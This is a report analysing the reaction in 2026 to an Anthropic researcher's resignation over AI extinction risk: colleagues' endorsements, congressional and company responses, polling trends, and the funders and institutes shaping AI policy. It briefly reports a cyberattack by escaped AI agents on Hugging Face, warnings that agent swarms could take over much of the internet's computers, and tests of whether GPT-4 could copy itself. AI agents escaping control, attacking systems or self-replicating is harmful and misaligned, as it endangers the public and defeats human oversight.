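The thread was unusual because Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track to prevent it. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Joe Benton and Samuel Marks, also supported Coxon's account. Based on the times encoded in X's post IDs, Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, Benton three and a half hours after it and Marks about six. The agreement therefore began the same evening,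 before days of coverage could have pressured anyone to agree.

The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and that two OpenAI safety staff said the companies should slow down. It also reports that the first post in Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, though one person can account for several views. The post in which Coxon made the claim about everyone dying had far fewer. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows it with about 24 million views on 10 September, when the first post had already passed 100 million.

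### The reaction in Congress

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that most were Democrats but a handful were Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees much technology policy, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

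Several of the proposals were older than the resignation. After Coxon's thread, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but he had already been working on it. Ted Lieu, who had pressed for AI rules since 2023, used the thread to promote his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems.

It is harder to tell whether everyone else had already been worried or had only noticed that voters were frightened. Lambert suspects that many took up the concern because it had become popular.

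Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. He told CNN that he favoured a "partnership" with the companies (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). Many Democrats spoke of taking up the issue in 2027 if they won the midterms, which they did.

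Some Democrats weren't persuaded either. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who brought the lawmaker such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI, so support for the committee wasn't always a sign of fear.

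### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower improvement in AI's abilities. He wrote that two things had convinced him over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he said had shown a swarm of agents behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more skilled swarm with similar goals could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

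The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

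Amodei changed his mind about policy more than about danger. He had already warned of civilisation-level damage in a 38-page essay in January, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought the models were a "gold mine" for such research, so extra time had become valuable.

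The dates at least partly support Amodei's account of his reasons. He signed the employees' letter about pacing AI on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack and six weeks before Coxon resigned. The resignation therefore can't have given him the idea, though it may well have determined when he published. On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

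Coxon and Amodei still wanted different measures. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### Why this warning spread

Leike is the best comparison because his warning seemed likely to spread further than Coxon's. He was more senior, he had led safety work, and OpenAI was already famous. But their posts differed more than Lichtenberg suggests in calling them nearly identical. Leike did say that building machines smarter than people was dangerous, but his main complaint was that OpenAI neglected safety. Coxon's was that AI might soon kill everyone and that its builders knew it, which is a more newsworthy claim.

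Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, is a useful second comparison because so little time separates him from Coxon:

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | 169 million in five days |
| Work | Led alignment research | Safeguards | Training more capable models |
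| Warning | Products come before safety | "The world is in peril" | AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Recent attack by escaped AI agents | No | No | Yes |
| Senior colleagues publicly agreed about extinction | None known | None known | Yes, within hours |
| Employer close to a stock market listing | No | Not imminent | Yes |

Nearly every row changes in the last column, so the three cases aren't enough to isolate a cause. They are some evidence against explanations that rely on slow trends. Kahn suggests that people's experience with AI agents had made loss of control easier to imagine. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it, and many people were already using agents in February, when Sharma's warning went almost unnoticed.

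Slow trends can have sudden effects, though. Suppose that each person who sees a post leads *R* others to see it, on average. If *R* is below 1, a post that starts with *N* viewers ends with

$$\frac{N}{1-R}$$

A post reaches five times its starting audience when *R* is 0.8 and about 143 times when *R* is 0.993. People would therefore need to be only about a quarter more inclined to pass a post on to produce a gap as large as the one between Leike and Coxon. A 28-fold difference in view counts doesn't mean that the public had become 28 times more worried, and polls taken before and after are a better measure of belief.

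The Hugging Face attack could easily have caused that extra willingness to share. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) quotes a colleague at Fortune, Emily Forlini, who argues that the attack gave the public a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Forlini also mentions growing concern about data centres and jobs, which may have made people more receptive to the message.

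The pending stock market listings gave investors and business reporters a reason to care. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, whereas OpenAI had no such plans when Leike left. This may explain some of the coverage in the financial press, but it does little to explain why the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

Some of the reach was also planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert calls this normal, opportunistic media coordination and thinks nobody involved expected the result. Publicity can give a post a large starting audience, but it can't make senior staff at the company agree with it.

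paddo considers that agreement decisive. In 2024 OpenAI wasn't entirely silent, since Sam Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had more to do. But no senior colleague who still worked there confirmed a fear of extinction. Coxon, unlike Leike, had made a claim that his colleagues were in a position to confirm. Nobody can check in 2026 whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, but Hubinger can certainly say whether he believes it might. Yudkowsky's account of alarms fits this well: people who had seen the smoke now saw others in the room stand up.

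The reverse case is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who told reporters in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. His claim also drew heavy press coverage, but Google and most specialists rejected it, Google fired him, and the coverage faded.

Most likely, the attack made people ready to listen, and the colleagues' agreement then made the warning hard to dismiss. The two weren't independent. More than 1,100 employees had already signed the July letter, which probably made it easier for Hubinger and others to speak in September. None of this shows that most people at the companies share Coxon's view, because those who disagreed had less reason to reply. Lambert thinks a substantial group shares it but isn't sure it is a majority.

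### Alarmism or salesmanship

Critics of the warnings made two almost opposite charges. On 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei complaining of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing" comments. He wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno couldn't understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings in a product that it said might lead to their extinction. Investors were then discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion.

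In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) revives the complaint that warnings of extinction work as advertising. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further and describes the threat to humanity as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

One answer to Moreno's question is that someone can believe that a technology is dangerous, that others will build it anyway, and that it is better to have a careful company in the lead. Coxon described this as Anthropic's reasoning, and left because he thought it reckless. The sales theory is harder to rule out for chief executives, but it fits the September warnings badly. Coxon gave up shares to make his, and a head of alignment admitted that his company has no plan clearly on track, which would be an odd way to promote it.

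Critics who thought the companies were trying to shape their own regulation had better evidence. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026) linked the warnings to the midterm elections and the expected listings, and described both companies as trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee that safety groups and many Democrats feared would let the industry police itself. But Anthropic was sceptical of those talks, so the two companies weren't acting together.

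Karpf (2026) makes the point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* without accusing anybody of lying. He is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, and he agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that race, and Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

Lambert doubts the insiders' judgement more than their motives. He says people at the leading companies, and at Anthropic especially, work with a "religious energy" and lose touch with how others see AI. If so, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks, because they work in the same offices and hear the same forecasts.

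### What the companies did

Altman said on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, that OpenAI favoured an industry-wide slowdown. He hinted to Fortune that talks with rivals had begun and might soon produce an announcement. No joint slowdown appears to have followed by early December. Altman also ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026, partly because of concern about the safety of the latest models, though he indicated that the business wasn't ready either.

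By late November, Anthropic had voluntarily let outside evaluators begin working inside the company, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He noted that the White House accord of September had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still rejected a full stop to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable.

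He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

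Unlike signing a letter, delaying puts a company at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. But the delay may not gain much time. It is only six weeks, and in September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Anthropic also continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the delay doesn't bind any other company.

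## News coverage and public opinion

Americans became much more uneasy about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, and have mostly stayed that way. The share who worry that AI could end humanity has fallen and risen again since then. But in June 2026, voters who thought extinction was likely were barely more likely than others to treat AI as a leading political issue, which may help explain why politicians could ignore their fears for so long.

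### How much coverage, and of what

There doesn't appear to be a continuous count of news stories about extinction or loss of control from 2014 to 2026. Several studies cover parts of the period, but they counted different things.

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of New York Times articles in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They found that coverage of AI had grown sharply since 2009 and had always been more optimistic than pessimistic. Fear of losing control of AI became more common towards the end of the period, in 2016. Coverage had been growing for five years when Stephen Hawking warned about AI in December 2014, so the warnings from famous people that winter added to an existing trend.

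The jump in 2023 was much larger. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. Attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the release. Articles also focused more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely to danger. GPT-4 and the pause letter came out in the same six months, so the total can't show how much of the coverage the letter produced.

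Even so, extinction seems to have been a small part of what people read about AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted coverage of those harms in 27 countries into categories. Harms to society received the most coverage, and existential risks were near the bottom. A few front-page stories may still influence a politician more than hundreds on inside pages.

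The length of each wave of extinction coverage is harder to establish. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports the closest thing to a measure for September 2026, a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on the 20th. In the poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. That is a very large audience for a technology policy story, although people tend to overstate how much news they follow.

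### General unease since 2021

The Pew Research Center has put the same question to Americans every year since 2021: does the growing use of AI in daily life make them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? These are the percentages who were more concerned, from McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
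|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Pew did its 2022 interviews in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and its 2023 interviews around the start of August. The 14-point rise therefore happened within eight months. That period also included the Bing incident, the release of GPT-4, two open letters, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and many people's first conversation with a chatbot. Over the same months, AI researchers' timelines were getting shorter, but their median estimate of the risk did not change.

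The national figure hardly changed after 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

Young people's growing concern probably has more to do with work than with extinction. McClain and Park report that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Pew's question mentions daily life but not catastrophe, so a person can answer "more concerned" because of deepfakes, job losses or cheating at school. The question is therefore a poor measure of belief in AI risk, though it measures unease about AI well.

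### Concern about the end of humanity

A more relevant question, which the polling company YouGov has asked on and off since April 2023, is how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race". The business publisher MarketingProfs reported the 2024 result, and the other results come from YouGov (2023) and its later polls.

| Dates | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned | Source |
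|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | YouGov |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% | YouGov |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | YouGov |
| Early 2026, asked about "a technology" | not given | 41% | YouGov |

The fall from 46% to 36% is too large to be chance. AI became considerably more capable over those 20 months, so public concern can't simply have tracked its capabilities. The first poll came within a week of the pause letter's publication, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage, and the pattern fits alarm that slowly faded. But question order may also have contributed. In April 2023 YouGov asked the question last of three, and the earlier questions about AI may have made people more likely to say that it worried them.

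The rise in the first half of 2025 is less certain. The June poll has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}$$

and the observed difference is 6. It does have some support from another YouGov question, though. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, according to YouGov, and YouGov (2026) found it at 46% the following spring. Whatever soured people on AI in early 2025 had done so before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out and more than a year before the Hugging Face attack.

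The early 2026 figure isn't comparable with the others in the series, because YouGov had replaced "AI" with "a technology". People often fear a named danger more than a general one, even though logically at least as many should worry about any technology ending humanity as about AI in particular.

The change in 2023 was more sudden in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points that year, after six years of tracking.

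"Concerned" is also an awkward word for tracking opinion over time. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance may be very concerned because the stakes are so high, while someone who gives it 30% may not be concerned because they feel they can't do anything about it. Americans also say they worry about many things when a pollster lists them. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more people than AI did.

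The wording of a poll question can change the results much more than three years of events have. When researchers asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction over the next century, about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change. In an August 2023 YouGov survey, as summarized by the radio station WIOD in *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The second question was only about whether something is possible, so even a confident optimist might agree. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on public opinion about AI is rare, and most claims that public fear has "surged" compare answers to different questions.

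### Polls after the resignation

Several pollsters questioned Americans in the two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Public First asked the most direct question, in a poll of 2,064 adults for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) adds these together to get 63%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) overstates the result, since the total is a majority only if it includes people who called the risk moderate.

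Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The words "could potentially" make this easy to agree with. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

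None of these results shows that the resignation changed anyone's mind, because the pollsters hadn't published answers to the same questions from just before it. On a different subject, Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* correctly calls this the highest level since the question was first asked in March, but each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

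General attitudes to AI seem to have changed little after the largest burst of attention to AI risk so far. But these questions may be the wrong ones for detecting a change, because a person who now fears that AI will kill everyone in 2035 can still find it useful in 2026.

| Poll | Interviews | Before or after 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 September | After |
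| CBS News | Published by 18 September | Probably after |
| Reuters and Ipsos | 17–20 September | After |
| Economist and YouGov | 18–21 September | After |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Almost certainly after |
| YouGov on liberals and conservatives | Published by mid-September | Unclear |

The September polls are more informative about whom people believed. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People apparently distrusted the executives but believed them on this point, which makes sense if they thought the warnings went against the executives' own interests.

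Support for slowing AI development was broad, but the share of people who wanted to pause it depended on the options in the poll. When Public First gave two options, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac gave four, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause seem willing to accept a milder option if the poll includes one.

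### Belief without priority

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI as important.

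Voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. While 27% thought extinction likely, 25% thought so without ranking AI as a top issue, so only about 2% did both. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because the figures are rounded, the two groups may not differ at all.

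One possible reason is that many people who say "likely" in a poll don't really believe it. They may be expressing a general dislike of AI, or giving the first answer that comes to mind on something they have never thought about. Others may believe it but expect extinction to be far off, or think no politician could prevent it. The limit of two issues also matters, since a voter who can't pay the rent will name the cost of living first, whatever they think about the long-term risks of AI. AI researchers show a milder version of the same gap. Only 3% of those O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk as their biggest worry.

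Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change very quickly, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a priority. September 2026 partly tested this, because a resignation and a hack that did limited damage were enough to get most people's attention. Asking the same voters again for their top two issues would measure the effect of those events better than another question about extinction.

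A panel survey from earlier that year supports the idea that people respond to what is near them. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again between mid-June and 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The results are in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

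| | Feb.–March | June–July | Average change within each person (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 points (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 points (+9.0 to +16.1) |

In four months, opposition to data centres rose by about an eighth of the population, while the average view of AI's overall impact stayed about the same. But individuals' two answers about overall impact had a correlation of only 0.64, so many people changed their minds, in both directions, or had no settled view.

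### Left and right

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI could end humanity, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. If liberals make up a little over a quarter of adults, their increase alone would raise the national figure by about five points.

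The gap between Democrats and Republicans had probably begun to open before Coxon's resignation. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending humanity in early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. After the resignation, the size of the gap depended on the question. In Politico's September poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to think it almost certain. A week later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. That question covered all of AI's risks, including those to jobs and privacy.

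An obvious and plausible explanation is that voters follow their parties, though none of these polls tests it. Trump promoted AI development and dismissed the idea of extinction, and leading technology companies had drawn closer to his administration. This gave liberals new reasons to distrust AI and conservatives reasons to give it the benefit of the doubt. Some of the change could also come from people changing how they describe their politics. YouGov questioned different people in 2023 and 2026, and those who called themselves liberals in 2026 weren't quite the same group as those who did in 2023.

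Party loyalty can't fully explain Republicans' views on AI, because they turned against it where it affected their neighbourhoods. In the Annenberg surveys, Republican opposition to local data centres rose from 39% to 54%, slightly more than Democratic opposition did. By the summer, 58% of Republicans also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Does fear of extinction distract from other harms?

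Critics of the 2023 letters said talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then rated how much various outcomes worried them.

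Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were already much more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. The samples were large enough that a substantial drop in concern about immediate harms would very probably have shown up.

The experiments provide stronger evidence against distraction among individual readers than among newspapers and legislative committees. A reader can rate every risk as highly worrying, but newspapers have limited space and committees have limited time, so attention to superintelligence could displace attention to hiring algorithms. Testing this would require counting news stories and hearings.

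The limited polling from September 2026 doesn't suggest that fear of rogue AI had displaced the public's other fears. After weeks of news stories about escaped agents, Quinnipiac University found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves.

News items can also raise people's estimates of the risk for a few minutes, as they did in the Existential Risk Observatory's test. YouGov's polls from 2023 and 2024 are a reason to expect such effects to fade, since concern fell by ten points after news coverage turned to other topics.

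### Do legislators respond?

Legislators talked about AI much more in 2023, when news coverage and public unease also jumped. Stanford University's annual *AI Index* counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. The next edition, which covered 75 countries, counted 1,557 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024. The two totals for 2023 differ, so the editions can't be joined into one series, but mentions evidently grew faster in 2023 than in 2024.

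These counts are little help in tracing concern about AI risk, because a speech about AI in farming counts the same as one about extinction, and a speech against regulation counts the same as one in favour. ChatGPT could also have caused the coverage, the unease and the speeches without any of them influencing the others.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy on behalf of a think tank, randomly varying the message. Legislators engaged more with the material when the email contained a story or expert information than when it only described the organisation, and the two worked about equally well. A vivid news story could plausibly have a similar effect, though following a link is weak evidence that a legislator would vote for a bill.

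Opinion polls can also change legislators' votes, at least on simpler questions. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico's voters about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. No comparable experiment on AI risk appears to exist.

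In September 2026 many members of Congress probably reacted to the news before they had seen any polling. Dozens had called for action within three days of Coxon's resignation, and Public First didn't begin its interviews until the fifth. On the same morning that it reported Politico's results, Common Dreams quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, calling for mandatory safeguards and testing. Members may still have been anticipating what voters would think.

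Public opinion alone wasn't enough to get a law passed. In early 2026, two thirds of Americans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but Republican leaders in Congress still showed little urgency in September. If only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, a politician can ignore what the rest think about it and lose few votes. Data centres are a more immediate problem for an incumbent, because by July 44% of Americans strongly opposed having one built nearby.

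## Research institutes, funders and direct briefing of officials

Politicians who suddenly want to act on AI need proposals, and a few research institutes had spent years preparing them. Some of their ideas reached official texts within a year of ChatGPT's release. It is much harder to show that the institutes changed what officials believed. Direct briefing may have done so in Britain, where 125 lawmakers had by May 2026 signed a statement mentioning extinction, but nobody measured their views beforehand.

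### The slow route

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes when people see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood allows it, all at the same time. These moments often pass in less time than it takes to write a good proposal, so a donor who wants to influence policy can fund an institute to train specialists and publish proposals beforehand. Some of the specialists take government jobs, and they know where to find proposals when a minister asks for ideas.

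AI risk had institutes like this long before it had much political attention:

| Institute | Founded | Known funding | Links to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000, under another name | $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 | Few |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005, closed 2024 | About £13 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018 | Jason Matheny, later at the White House, had worked there |
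| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Early money from Jaan Tallinn | Its co-founder Martin Rees already sat in the House of Lords |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 | Mostly lobbying from outside |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018, independent since 2021 | Largely Open Philanthropy | Jade Leung went on to Britain's AI institute and then advised the prime minister |
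| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | 2019 | $55 million from Open Philanthropy at the start, $42 million more in 2021 | Matheny and Ben Buchanan went to the White House |

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that it also gave $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 to RAND, a think tank with close ties to the US government, for work on AI and biosecurity. It had given another $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. The institutes, the statement and some of the expert testimony to Congress therefore shared a funder and were not separate signs that concern was spreading.

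Matheny's career follows the slow route almost exactly. After leaving Oxford, he ran a US intelligence research agency, became CSET's founding director, oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and then became head of RAND.

But preparation achieved little while politicians weren't interested. The White House gave MIRI's concerns little weight in 2016, when the institute was already 16 years old.

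### From a paper to an official text

Two documents can recommend the same thing without one having influenced the other. Governments already require safety tests for drugs and aircraft, so an official who suggests testing AI models needn't have read any paper on the subject. An unusual detail that appears in both documents is better evidence of influence than a shared recommendation.

One such detail is self-replication. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. In May *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by researchers from DeepMind, GovAI, OpenAI and elsewhere, proposed regular tests for dangerous abilities, including this one. In July the White House announced that seven AI companies had voluntarily committed to examine, among other things, whether their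 models could copy themselves. Few officials would have thought of that unprompted, but the idea may have reached them through the companies, since OpenAI had arranged the GPT-4 test and was one of the seven. Christiano joined the US government's AI institute in 2024.

Compute thresholds are a second case. The computation used to train a language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens of training text}$$

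where a token is a word or part of one. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors, gave 10<sup>26</sup> as an example of where special rules might begin. President Biden's executive order used the same number that October to decide which models companies had to report.

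The striking match could have arisen without the paper's influence, because 10<sup>26</sup> was the first power of ten above the compute used to train the largest models of the time. Anyone who wanted a round number that spared existing models would have had few other choices. (The European Union chose 10<sup>25</sup>.) RAND staff had also helped to draft the order, which was a more direct route to influence than a published paper.

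Licensing made less progress than testing and reporting. Politico reports that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a plan to license advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September, but Congress never passed it. Alstott's plan may have contributed to their proposal, but Sam Altman had also publicly asked the Senate for licences in May. Testing and reporting were much easier for companies and politicians to accept, which probably mattered more than how well anyone had argued for them.

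Alstott also testified to a Senate panel about existential risk that September. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The following April, Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of extreme risks from AI. The public record contains little stronger evidence of an expert changing a legislator's mind, but "underscored" suggests that Romney was already afraid.

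### Paid fellows in Congress

Congress has too few experts of its own. Noveck (2025) testified to Congress that committee staffs were about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that expertise at the agencies that do research and audits for Congress had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Outside groups fill some of the gap by paying for fellows to work in congressional offices for a year or two.

Open Philanthropy advertised fellowships for 2022 in its *Technology Policy Fellowship*. That year it also set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* says Horizon aims to create a pipeline of public servants who understand technology. Politico found that by October 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal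 agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and Senator Richard Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Critics told Politico that this amounted to capture. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to write laws on subjects in which their backers had a stake. The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that licences would entrench the leading companies, and that talk of extinction would distract Congress from present harms. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would focus on AI once, briefly, and then move on, so it mattered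 a great deal which topic it chose.

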